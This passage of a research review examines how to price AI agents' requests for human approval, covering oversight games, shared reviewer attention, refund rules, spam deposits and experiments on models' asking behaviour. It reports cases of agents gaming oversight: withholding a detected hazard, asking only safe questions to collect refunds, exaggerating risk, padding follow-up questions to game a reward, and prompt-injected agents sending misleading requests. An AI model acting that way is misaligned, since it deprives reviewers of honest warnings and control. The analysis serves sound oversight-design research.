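The Oversight Game also assumes that both players know the same facts. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each player private information. The agent knows how risky its proposed action is, and the human knows how much each possible outcome matters.

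In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The grab is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 points if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points and would approve it if asked. The robot would lose 100 points by asking and the answer would change nothing, so it goes ahead and probably topples the stack.

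The outcome is different if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because the operator can then infer from the request that she should refuse. The robot sees a 50% chance that she minds falling stacks as much as the figures suggest. Asking therefore saves 420 points on average and is worthwhile at any price below that. Above 420 points, the robot would stay silent about a danger it had already detected. This ceiling doesn't depend on how rare hazards are, because the robot has already found one when it decides whether to ask.

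The operator would refuse only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. If the robot also asked about sound shelves, the warning would work only while more than about one request in three concerned a real hazard. Tong points out that scarce requests are informative. So a price can be useful even when the reviewer has plenty of time, because it gives them a reason to take a request seriously. This matters most when the reviewer cannot check the danger.

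The operator also has to know how the robot decides when to ask. Tong considers an operator who takes a request into account only from the next round. The robot then has to pay for a first warning that changes nothing before its later warnings can work. Since later benefits count for less, the most it should pay is somewhat below 420 points. The operator could also learn from experience without any requests, but in this example that would mean watching stacks fall.

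### Several agents sharing one person

When several agents share a reviewer, the right price for one agent's request depends on what the others need. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) work out how in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, though they study clarifying questions, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase, rather than requests for permission. Each agent can search old records for the answer, do other work or ask the person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question per period. A central program decides for all the agents.

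The model has one charge for notifying the person and another for the time the person spends answering. An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and if it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question and pays only for the notification. An agent with no other work left should continue to search while it waits as long as

*q* × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, *η* is the charge for an answer, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, *a* is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and *c* is now the cost of a search. Each failed search makes the next one less promising, so eventually the agent should just wait.

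The notification charge affects when the agent asks. In one example, a period of delay and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The agent should ask at once if the notification charge is 1.5 or less. It should ask after one failed search if the charge is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Approval requests could also have separate charges for the notification and the answer, so that an agent that found a safer action while waiting could withdraw its request and pay only for the notification.

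Sometimes an agent should ask more often. If it has other work to do, it can ask early and do that work while it waits. In another example, when the agent was given one unit of other work, the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75%, and this was still the best strategy. A designer who judges agents only by how seldom they ask would wrongly mark this strategy down.

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own urgency and difficulty is always best for deciding which question the person should answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, at an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for starting with B.

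If we add task C, which is the least urgent but which only the person can resolve, the person should start with B, at a cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with A. While the person deals with B, the agent on task A searches the records, and if it succeeds, the person is free for C. The order of A and B has reversed although neither task has changed, so no score calculated from each task alone can rank them correctly in both cases.

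Calculating the best plan for many agents is too slow, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from pairs. For each pair of tasks, they calculate how many more points the two lose when they share a person than when each has its own, and call the difference the "pairwise price of shared attention". Suppose two tasks need only an answer from the person, who is available half the time. One task loses 4 points per period of delay and the other loses 1. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2 points. The program adds up these prices for all pairs and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total. If only the person can supply the missing answers, that plan loses at most twice as many points as the best possible plan.

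In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible plan. It cost 18% less than always asking the most urgent question and 29% less than searching once and then asking. Most of that saving came from deciding sensibly for each agent. A version that did this but ignored the sharing cost an average of only 1.24% more than the best plan, though 21% more in the worst case. Taking the sharing into account saved more as the number of tasks grew, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

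Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out sets of four purchasing tasks, with a scripted person answering their questions. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, pricing the shared attention saved 11.2% on average. The result varied widely, with only ten sets of tasks, but the theory had predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When searches were equally expensive but the person was always available, pricing saved nothing, so a company whose reviewers answer at once has little to gain from it.

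The person in this model always answers correctly and never tires, so the price covers time and delay but not fatigue. The program also needs an estimate of how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues set this estimate 0.2 too low, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program's costs rose to 0.74% above those of the best plan on average and 10.3% in the worst case. The version that ignored the sharing did better with the same wrong estimate, at 0.53% and 5.8%.

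## Should the price be refunded when the request is approved?

An agent that is charged a flat price for each request loses points even when the request prevents a disaster. To avoid this, a designer might refund the price in some cases. Refunding it on approval gives the agent no reason to be selective about its requests, even though approval suggests that the agent proposed something acceptable.

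### Four rules compared

With a flat fee, the earlier asking rule still applies. The agent asks when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *r* is the reviewer's catch rate, *L* is the agent's loss from harm and *c* is the price.

With a flat fee, the agent always pays *c*, so it asks when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

With a refund on approval, the agent pays only after a refusal. Its expected charge is *c* × *p* × *r*, so it asks when

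*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* × *p* × *r*

The chance of a refusal appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, leaving *L* > *c*. A riskier action makes asking more useful, but it also makes the agent more likely to pay, in the same proportion. The agent therefore asks about every action with any risk if harm (*L*) counts for more than the price (*c*), and about none if it counts for less.

The earlier case had 1,000 actions: 900 with a 0.1% risk of harm, 90 with 2% and 10 with 30%. Harm counted for 100 points, the reviewer caught 90% of it, and a flat fee of 1 point per request cut the requests to 100. If the fee is refunded on approval, the agent asks about all 1,000 actions, even at a price of 99 points. At a price of 1 point, it would expect to lose only 5.1 points in total, because the reviewer refuses about five requests.

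With a refund on refusal, the agent pays only for approved requests. It asks when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c* × (1 − *p* × *r*), which rearranges to

*p* × *r* > *c* / (*L* + *c*)

If the price is refunded when a request is refused, the agent's decision to ask depends on risk again. At a price of 1, the agent asks when the chance of a refusal is above 1/101, or just under 1%. That chance is 0.09% for a low-risk action, 1.8% for a medium-risk one and 27% for a high-risk one, so the agent makes the same 100 requests as with a flat fee. The two rules lead to different requests only when the price is large compared with the harm. At a price of 30, the agent makes no requests under a flat fee, but with a refund on refusal it still asks about the ten riskiest actions.

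The designer could also have the reviewer refund any request they judge worth making, whether or not they approve it. If the reviewer gives a refund with probability *j*, the expected charge is *c* × (1 − *j*), and the agent asks when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c* × (1 − *j*). A reviewer with perfect judgment would refund all 100 requests about medium-risk and high-risk actions, including those they approved, and none of the rest.

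| Rule | Requests at price 1 | At price 20 | At price 30 | At price 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund on approval | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Refund on refusal | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Refund if worth asking, with a perfect judge | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### Why an agent should not lose by asking a good question

The best argument for refunds, shown in the last row of the table, is that they can make a wider range of prices work. This matters because a designer seldom knows the right price. In this example, a flat fee has to be between 0.09 and 1.8 points to produce the right 100 requests, and a refund on refusal barely widens that range. If the reviewer refunds the fee for every good question, any price above 0.09 works, so the designer can set it high enough to stop needless requests without deterring the agent from making useful ones.

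The reviewer doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the reviewer wrongly keeps the price of one good question in ten and wrongly refunds nine needless questions in ten. The agent still makes the right requests at any price between 0.9 and 18 points.

Refunds could also help during training. Many forms of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose the task includes an action with a 2% risk of harm, and four attempts ask about it while four go ahead without asking. In 92% of such groups, none of the four that went ahead causes harm, so they all outscore the attempts that asked, whose scores are reduced by the price. The rare disasters outweigh this advantage on average, but a model that trains on too few of them may learn not to ask. Refunding the price of good questions would remove the disadvantage of asking them.

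Some training methods make the problem worse by limiting the range of scores. Sun and colleagues kept each attempt's total score between 0 and 1, so a penalty for a bad question couldn't lower the score of an attempt that had already failed. Under the same limits, a catastrophe would count no more than an ordinary failure.

Refunding the price when a request is refused doesn't solve this, because most good questions end in approval. Even for the actions with a 30% risk, the reviewer approves 73% of requests, and the agent pays for each of those although it was right to ask. It would pay even more often with a real reviewer. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, so an agent that asked about each one would have got a refund about one time in seven.

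### What an agent could learn under each rule

With a flat fee, an agent gains nothing by making its request look better than it is, because the fee is the same whatever the reviewer decides. But the fee may have no effect in training that compares attempts with one another. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes agents that ask each other for facts. The scoring rule deducts 0.05 points for each speaking turn, but every attempt in a comparison has this deduction, so it cancels out and doesn't affect what the model learns. A fee on approval requests would cancel out in the same way if a fixed rule triggered one request in every attempt.

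A refund on approval can lead an agent to ask only safe questions. Suppose the price is 20 points, the agent's training undervalues harm at 10 points, and graders who like cautious behaviour give it 0.1 points for each request. The agent then gains by asking only when the chance of a refusal is below 1%. It would ask about the 900 low-risk actions and take the 100 riskier ones without review. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, so they would also refund nearly every charge.

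If the reviewer sometimes refused safe actions, a refundable price would again deter some requests. At a price of 1, wrongly refusing about 9% of safe actions would be enough to stop the low-risk requests. But the agent would then be charged for the reviewer's mistakes, and it could avoid the charge by asking about actions that look harmless rather than actions that matter.

A refund on refusal gives an agent an incentive to make an action look riskier than it is, but the incentive is limited because a refused agent doesn't get to act. If the action is worth five points to the agent and the price is one, exaggerating the danger to get it refused would lose five points to save one. The agent gains only if the action is worth less to it than the price, as an optional clean-up might be. It also can't profit from proposing something outrageous just to have it refused, since the refund never exceeds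 the price, though it could if the designer added a bonus for refused requests.

When the reviewer judges whether a question was worth asking, the agent may learn to please the reviewer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained it partly on tasks in which a simulated user left out information and the model had to ask for it. The model then started asking unnecessary follow-up questions in other conversations. The developers treated these questions as a way of gaming the part of the reward that measured which answers people prefer. They added one grader that penalised unnecessary follow-ups and another that penalised asking for clarification instead of answering, and weighted each penalty by how often it agreed with human labels. The number of follow-ups fell, but that doesn't prove that the model kept the useful ones.

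Judging whether a question was worth asking also takes effort. A tired reviewer who approves by habit would probably mark every question as worth asking too, which would make asking free again. The designer could give the task to a model instead. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents work with people, has a model score each request for authorisation from 0 to 2. The score depends on whether the request was timely, concerned a high-stakes, ambiguous or protected action, and did not seek trivial approval. A designer could use the score to decide whether to return none, half or all of the price. But an agent that never asks receives no score, so the designer would still have to penalise harm separately.

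### A deposit that the recipient can keep

Sending an e-mail costs almost nothing, so e-mail has the same imbalance as free approval requests. *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) proposed a deposit called an attention bond as a remedy for spam.

When a stranger writes, the recipient's mail server rejects the message until it has confirmation that the sender has placed a deposit with an escrow agency, a third party that holds the money. The recipient sets the amount and, after reading the message, can keep the deposit for any reason. If they do nothing, the agency returns it after a time. They can also add the sender to a list of people who don't need a deposit.

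This arrangement is close to refunding the deposit whenever the recipient judges that the question was worth asking. The default matters a great deal if the recipient is tired, because someone who clicked through requests without thinking would return every deposit. If the agency instead kept deposits unless someone asked for their return, the same recipient would in effect charge a flat fee.

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) develops the idea into a fuller model. Each message has one value to the sender and another, possibly negative, to the recipient. The sender knows what the message is worth to them, but the recipient has to read it to find out its value to them. If the deposit is *φ* and the recipient keeps it with probability *k*, the sender expects to lose *kφ*. The sender therefore writes only if the message is worth more to them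 than the cost of sending it plus *kφ*. The recipient gets the value of the message plus *kφ*, minus the cost of reading.

### Can a deposit beat a perfect filter?

Both papers claim that a deposit can do better than a perfect filter, meaning a free one that blocks exactly the messages that aren't worth the recipient's time. Such a filter would block a message that slightly annoys the recipient even if it greatly benefits the sender. With a deposit, the sender can pay the recipient to read that message, and both can be better off.

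Suppose sending is free and a message is worth between 0 and 10 cents to the sender. After subtracting reading time, it is worth between −8 and +2 cents to the recipient, and all combinations are equally likely. The perfect filter delivers only the messages the recipient wants, which are a fifth of the total. For each message a sender would like to send, the recipient gains 0.2 cents on average, and the two sides together gain 1.2 cents.

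In the model, the best deposit for the recipient is 6.5 cents, which they keep every time. Senders then send only the 35% of messages that are worth more than 6.5 cents to them. The recipient loses 3 cents of time on the average message but collects 6.5, so they gain about 1.2 cents per potential message, and the two sides together gain about 1.8. The filter is better for the recipient when messages are worth less to senders. If a message were worth at most 4 cents to the sender, the recipient would gain 0.2 cents with the filter and only 0.06 with the deposit.

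In this calculation the recipient never returns a deposit, so the advantage over the filter comes from the payment, not the refund. That makes the result a poor guide for AI agents. Points deducted from an agent's score don't compensate anybody for reading a needless request. If the deposit were real money, users would often be paying themselves, since the person who reviews the requests may also pay for the agent.

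Screening does carry over. A recipient demands the same deposit from every stranger but can return it more often to senders whose messages they value, so a spammer expects to pay more than a long-lost friend. In their model, Loder and colleagues find that this happens when two groups of senders differ more in their average value to the recipient than in the most they could gain from a message. Otherwise, a self-interested recipient charges the welcome senders more because they can afford it.

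### Objections to the deposit

Recipients don't have to return deposits, and one who keeps them all is charging a flat fee. Loder and colleagues give four reasons why many would still return them. Returning a deposit shows the sender that the recipient wants to hear more. A reputation for returning deposits attracts good senders who would otherwise find writing too risky. Senders who can contact only a few people will prefer those who charge less. And two people who expect to write to each other often can save trouble by dropping deposits.

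Most of these reasons depend on senders being able to go elsewhere, but an agent usually can't choose another reviewer. The paper also considers giving kept deposits to a charity or the government, so that recipients have no motive to be greedy. Points have the same effect, because the reviewer never receives them. But then the reviewer has little reason to judge carefully, since marking a question as needless takes effort and earns nothing.

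Loder and colleagues (2004) acknowledge that cautious senders won't risk a deposit on a message that is valuable to the recipient but worth little to the sender. They therefore say that deposits may not suit anonymous tip lines or suggestion boxes, where any barrier could keep out useful information. This problem matters more for agents. A permission request is much like an anonymous tip, because the user gets most of the benefit from a warning and the agent may get none.

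Another critic, John Levine, doubted that the scheme could work. In *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, he predicted fake payments from fake banks, and swindlers who would trick people into writing to them and then keep the deposits. He estimated that if one message in a hundred involved a deposit, the system would need to handle about a thousand times as many transactions as PayPal did. He also argued that a two-dollar deposit would shut out a student in Iraq or someone at an internet café in Ghana. And he argued that if senders could prove their identity well enough for payments to work, recipients could judge them by reputation instead.

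Loder and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They admitted that the scheme needed cheap transfers and a large new payment network, but thought it would shift the fight against spam from filtering to cryptography, where defenders are stronger. They also argued that reputation isn't enough, because a spammer can take a new identity whenever the old one is ruined, and an honest stranger has no reputation yet.

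These practical objections mostly disappear when one company runs the agent, the software and the scoring, because it needs no banks and knows which agent sent each request. The objection about hijacked computers is harder to dismiss. Van Alstyne repeated the case for deposits in *Curing Spam* (2007), and Lim replied in the letter *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008). A "zombie" is a computer that an attacker controls without its owner's knowledge, so the owner would lose the deposits when the attacker sent spam. The 2004 paper had already warned that viruses might move money out of an owner's account.

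An attacker can similarly hijack an agent through prompt injection and may make it send misleading requests. A charge gives the attacker no reason to stop, because it lowers the agent's score or raises the user's bill. A cap on total charges would limit the loss, but an attacker who needs only one careless approval might succeed before reaching it.

### Postage and puzzles

A simpler proposal was to charge senders postage for e-mail. An article from the Cato Institute describes a version by Robert Kraut, James Morris and a colleague in which senders would choose how much to pay and the money would go to the recipient. Recipients could sort their mail by the amount and delete messages that carried too little. Unlike a deposit, the postage wouldn't be refunded if the message was welcome.

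Loder and colleagues describe an experiment by Kraut and others in which postage made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. Charges that varied with use reduced messages more than a flat charge for access. But recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was valuable. This weakens the hope that reviewers will take an approval request more seriously because the agent paid for it. Reviewers may need to be told what the payment means or learn it from experience.

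If the sender's gain is a poor guide to the recipient's, a uniform charge also blocks messages that the recipient would value highly but the sender barely cares about, and lets through unwelcome ones that are lucrative to send. A fee for bank reports has the same weakness, so it works only if banks have a good reason to report real crimes. A deposit can do better because the recipient decides whether to return it after reading the message, although a cautious sender may still not risk it.

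Computational puzzles, which Dwork and Naor proposed in the early 1990s, require the sender's machine to complete a calculation before the server accepts a message. One calculation is trivial for someone writing to a friend, but the computing time adds up for someone sending millions of messages. The scheme needs no banks, but the recipient gains nothing from the calculation, and nobody can refund the computing time if the message turns out to be welcome. Spammers can also make hijacked machines do the work, as Laurie and Clayton pointed out.

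A puzzle would make little sense for approval requests. The user usually pays for the agent's computing and waits for it to finish, so a puzzle would add to the burden that the price is supposed to reduce.

### How close have agent experiments come?

No published experiment appears to have charged an agent for asking a person for approval and then refunded the charge depending on the answer. A few experiments have tried parts of the idea with clarifying questions or with messages between agents.

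*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to charging only for questions that were not worth asking. It has 300 programming and database tasks in which people removed essential information or made it unclear, such as what counts as a "quick" pit stop in a question about motor racing. Each task has three to five gaps, which an agent usually can't notice until it starts work. A language model stands in for the person who answers the agent's questions. It supplies the missing information if a question addresses one of the gaps, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

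Trinh and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded it at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Counting only the per-question rewards and penalties, asking raises the expected reward when the question has more than a one-in-four chance of addressing a gap. On tasks held back from training, the model found more of the gaps, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

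So a model can learn to ask more questions and waste fewer of them if good questions earn points and bad ones lose points. But the points for good questions are a bonus rather than a refund. The model couldn't collect the bonus endlessly, because each task had only a few gaps and repeated questions lost points. An agent asking for permission, however, can always invent another dangerous action to ask about. The simulated person could also check each question against a list of the gaps, while a reviewer has to judge requests without one.

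*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* used a similar arrangement. An agent earned credit for a useful request but lost 0.1 points if it already had the information or no other agent could supply it. Software can check both of those conditions exactly, but it can't do the same for most questions of permission.

Sun and colleagues tested their trained agent with real people, and the test shows how a simulated judge can mislead. During training, the average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, and most of the additional ones were easy to answer. Without penalties for burdensome questions, the agent asked more and more burdensome ones instead. Thirty-three people with programming experience worked with the trained agent and two others on 100 software tasks. The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with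 35% for the other two.

Participants said the agent asked about the right number of questions 79% of the time, so most of them evidently welcomed the extra ones. But some criticised it for excessive or generic questions, and it asked more burdensome questions than the other agents, as well as more easy ones. The researchers attributed this partly to the difference in effort between simulated and real users. If a designer let a simulated reviewer decide the refunds, its decisions could differ from real users' judgments in the same way.

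Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, tested refundable deposits, but with AI agents as both senders and recipients. A sender could attach a deposit to move its message up the queue, and got the deposit back if the recipient read and answered. In one test, a requester had to find others with a shared interest while unwanted messages flooded every inbox. Agents that read messages in order of arrival never reached the request. When agents read messages with deposits first, the requester found about 60% of the agents it was looking for, whether the society had 1,000 members or 16,000.

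The deposits worked less well when other messages carried them too. In another test, an agent received 32 messages, and the one that mattered had a deposit, as did eight others. The agent read messages with deposits first, and it found the important one 39% of the time when it could read four messages and 92% of the time when it could read eight. If an attacker paid the required deposit, genuine requests lost the advantage of having paid it, and if the attacker paid double, they were not read at all.

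This experiment shows that deposits can help sort messages, but not that they make senders more selective, because the simulation fixed which messages carried deposits. The refund rule would also be useless for approval requests, because a reviewer normally answers every request, so every deposit would be returned and the agent could ask for free.

Another proposal ties the deposit to harm instead of to asking. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing resources and forfeit them if they break a contract. In the asking rule, this raises the loss *L* but doesn't change the price *c*, so an agent that cares about its deposit would ask more often. Requests would still need a price to keep the agent from asking about everything.

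## Do language models respond to a price on asking?

Under the asking rules above, an agent compares the price of a request with the benefit it expects. Language models often fail to make this comparison when the price is only a number in the prompt. Training changes their behaviour much more than a price in the prompt does, but they sometimes learn a fixed habit instead of learning to respond to the price.

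### A price in the prompt

You et al. ran the most thorough test of a stated price. They gave 2,291 multiple-choice questions to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each question, a model could answer alone or hand the question to an expert. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), the fixed fee for consulting (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and the waiting charge (six levels from 0 to 1.5 points). Each model saw every question under all 54 combinations.

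The researchers compared the models' choices with a rule that maximises the expected score. A model should consult the expert when

*z* < *a* − *f* − *w*

where *z* is the model's own chance of being right, *a* is the expert's accuracy, *f* is the fee and *w* is the waiting charge. To estimate *z*, they put each question to the model in a separate prompt that did not mention an expert, and then corrected its confidence to match how often it was actually right.

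Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a model is 70% sure of its answer, and the expert is right 95% of the time. With a fee of 0.1 points and a waiting charge of 0.1, consulting is worth 0.75 points on average, compared with 0.70 for answering alone, so the model should ask. If the waiting charge rises to 0.2, consulting is worth 0.65 points and the model should answer alone.

| Terms in the prompt | Asking under the rule | What the seven models did |
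|---|---|---|
| Waiting charge rises from 0 to 0.1 | falls by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points | from 0.6 points less to 14.4 points more |
| Expert accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with no charges | rises by 42.0 to 72.4 points | from 4.3 points less to 5.6 points more |
| Waiting charge of 0.8 | never | asked 20.3% to 96.2% of the time |
| Waiting charge of 1.5 | never | asked 20.8% to 94.1% of the time |

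The model's behavior in the last row is the hardest to justify. When asking deducts 1.5 points, the model ends up with −0.5 points even if the expert answers correctly, while a wrong answer of its own scores 0. Asking always scores lower than answering, so this result doesn't depend on the estimate of the model's confidence.

Four of the seven models asked more often, by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points, when the charge for waiting rose from zero to 0.1. Six of the seven asked more often at the highest charge than with no charge.

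All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, so they were not choosing at random. When waiting was free, they asked for help on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions they were least sure of and 0% to 52.0% of those they were most sure of. The price and quality of the help hardly affected how often they asked.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) found the same lack of response in robotics. After a robot failed, models had to choose between acting and asking a person. The stated cost of a question ranged from 1 to 10, and the best policy was to ask until the cost reached about 5.3 and then to act. None of the models adjusted to the cost. One, a Qwen model, always asked. Another, Cosmos-Reason2, asked between 11% and 89% of the time depending on the prompt's wording, but changing the cost made no difference.

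### Is the problem arithmetic?

A model might ignore a price because it can't do the arithmetic, or because it does the arithmetic but doesn't act on the result. To distinguish these explanations, You et al. used 400 problems that didn't include knowledge questions. Each problem stated the model's own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, and asked which choice would score higher on average.

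All seven models could tell which of two numbers was larger at least 98.5% of the time. But they picked the better choice in only 58.5% to 69.0% of the problems, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. When given both expected scores, already calculated, they picked the better choice in 83.4% to 99.7% of the problems. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in combining the numbers.

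Calculating the expected score for the models doesn't fix their behaviour on real questions, however. When the prompt supplied the expected score from consulting, all seven models still asked more often after the first small charge, by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points. In a further test on three of the models, a table of both expected scores lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points in the main version. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less.

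It is unclear why a charge would increase asking, but the extra words may draw attention to the expert. In prompts that deducted nothing for consulting, adding that the expert would reply after zero seconds still raised asking by 0.7 to 23.0 points in five of the seven models. If attention is the reason, a designer who adds a sentence about how disruptive interruptions are could get more of them.

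The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the models had to choose without first writing out intermediate steps. This makes the test a poor guide to agents that reason at length before they act, and two other groups have found that reasoning matters a great deal.

### Reasoning and known odds

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan application or whether readers would call a comment toxic. The model then chose either to implement its prediction or to escalate the decision to a person. The prompt included a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of similar applications.

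In some versions, the model was also told that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. It should then escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%, because at 75% the expected cost of an error (0.25 × 4 = 1) equals the cost of escalating.

| Share of correct decisions | No cost stated | Cost stated | More reasoning, no cost stated | More reasoning and cost stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
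| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

The stated cost of asking was nearly useless to the Qwen model without reasoning. GPT-5-mini made some use of it even at its lowest reasoning setting, but it also did best with more reasoning.

The same price would also affect models very differently, because they differ in how readily they ask without one. With no cost stated, GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions only when its accuracy was as low as about 53%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, escalated half when its accuracy was 91%. A price that made GPT-5-mini ask often enough would probably make GPT-5-nano ask far too much.

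Knowing the price of asking is of little use to a model that doesn't know its odds of being right. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) shows this with a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can guess or look inside a box first, but each look shrinks the prize. When the prompt gave the probability for each box, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of cases. Without the probabilities, which are needed to work out the best strategy, it did so in 23%. The result is more telling when the model had the probabilities but its reasoning mode was off, since it then followed the best strategy in only 20% of cases.

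In real work an agent has to estimate the odds itself. Ding and colleagues let the same model look up information before answering factual questions, with a penalty for lookups that varied from question to question. The model's stated confidence was off by an average of 62 percentage points. Without reasoning, it looked something up for 97.7% of the questions, regardless of the penalty. With reasoning, this fell to 61.4%, but the model still adjusted only weakly to the penalty. When the researchers put a corrected confidence figure in the prompt, the model looked things up often when the penalty was small and rarely when it was large, but its average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

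A wrong confidence estimate can do more harm than none. In the robot study, Cosmos-Reason2 asked least often when the prompt included a rule for deciding whether to ask. The rule relied on the model's stated confidence, which was always 100, so following it meant not asking even when the model needed help.

### What the strongest models do

Much of this evidence comes from small models. You et al. also ran a shorter version of their test on 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. When the charge for asking guaranteed a loss, 28 of the 46 clearly asked more than 5% of the time, and 16 asked more than half the time. The other 18 either asked rarely or answered too few questions for the researchers to be sure. So some models do avoid a certain loss, but a designer can't assume that a given model will.

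HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, tests models on programming and database tasks that are missing essential information. It covers more of the leading models from the first half of 2026, but it measures how well they ask questions when asking carries no penalty.

| Model | Tasks passed in at least one of three attempts | Gaps the model asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
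| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 18% | 56% |

The tasks were well within the models' abilities. Four leading models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when Trinh and colleagues supplied all the missing information, but 5% to 39% when the models had to ask for it.

An agent that weighed its losses correctly would ask about everything if asking were free. These models instead missed about half of the gaps or more, and between a third and two thirds of their questions were useless. According to the researchers' analysis of failed attempts, the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing.

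The HiL-Bench result seems to contradict the finding that models ask even when asking guarantees a loss, but the two tests presented the choice differently. You et al. listed the expert as an option beside every question. In HiL-Bench, an agent had to notice a gap partway through its work before it could consider asking. Charging for questions can't help an agent notice a gap, and it could discourage the agent from asking about the gaps it does notice.

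### A price in the reward

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 points for a useful question and a penalty of 0.1 points for a useless one. At the end of each task, they also added between 0 and 1 point, equal to the share of gaps the model had asked about.

The final term makes more questions worth asking. In a task with four gaps, asking about a new one earns 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end. A question is then worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a new gap, compared with 25% if we count only the immediate rewards. A model that asks one good question about each gap earns 2.2 points, and would lose only one point by also asking ten useless questions. The scheme therefore rewards good questions much more than it penalizes bad ones.

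The reward also includes nothing for completing the task. Even so, after training on 120 tasks, the model passed more of the 30 held-out tasks and asked better questions. Since the researchers did not train a version without the penalty, we can't tell how much the penalty contributed. The test was also small, with 30 tasks in each field.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a training method that rewards a model for the information it gains by asking a question. The model answers users' questions about documents, and some of these questions are ambiguous. For example, a user may ask for a company's operating loss when a table gives figures for two years. The model can ask the user, played by another model, what they meant.

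To value the reply, the method uses a frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training. It measures how probable the copy finds the correct answer with the user's reply and without it:

*IG* = log *P*(correct answer, given the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply)

The model's reward is 0.3 times this gain, within limits. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is about 1.39 and the reward is about 0.42 points. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" gets a vague reply, so the reward is almost zero.

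Training also uses a separate bonus to teach the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear query without asking.

| Reward used in training | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% |
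| Plus payment for information | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Plus both | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Before this stage of training, the model never asked questions. Rewarding correct answers barely changed that, even though a good question makes a correct answer more likely. Rewarding the model for the information it gained by asking also did little by itself, because it asked too rarely to receive that reward often. Most of the increase in asking came from the bonus.

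About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so a model that asks a clarifying question on 87.3% of those and 26.0% of the rest would put about six in ten of its questions to users who had already been clear. The outcome also depends on the model. With the same rewards, Gemma-2-9B was more selective, asking on 81.3% of the ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of the clear ones.

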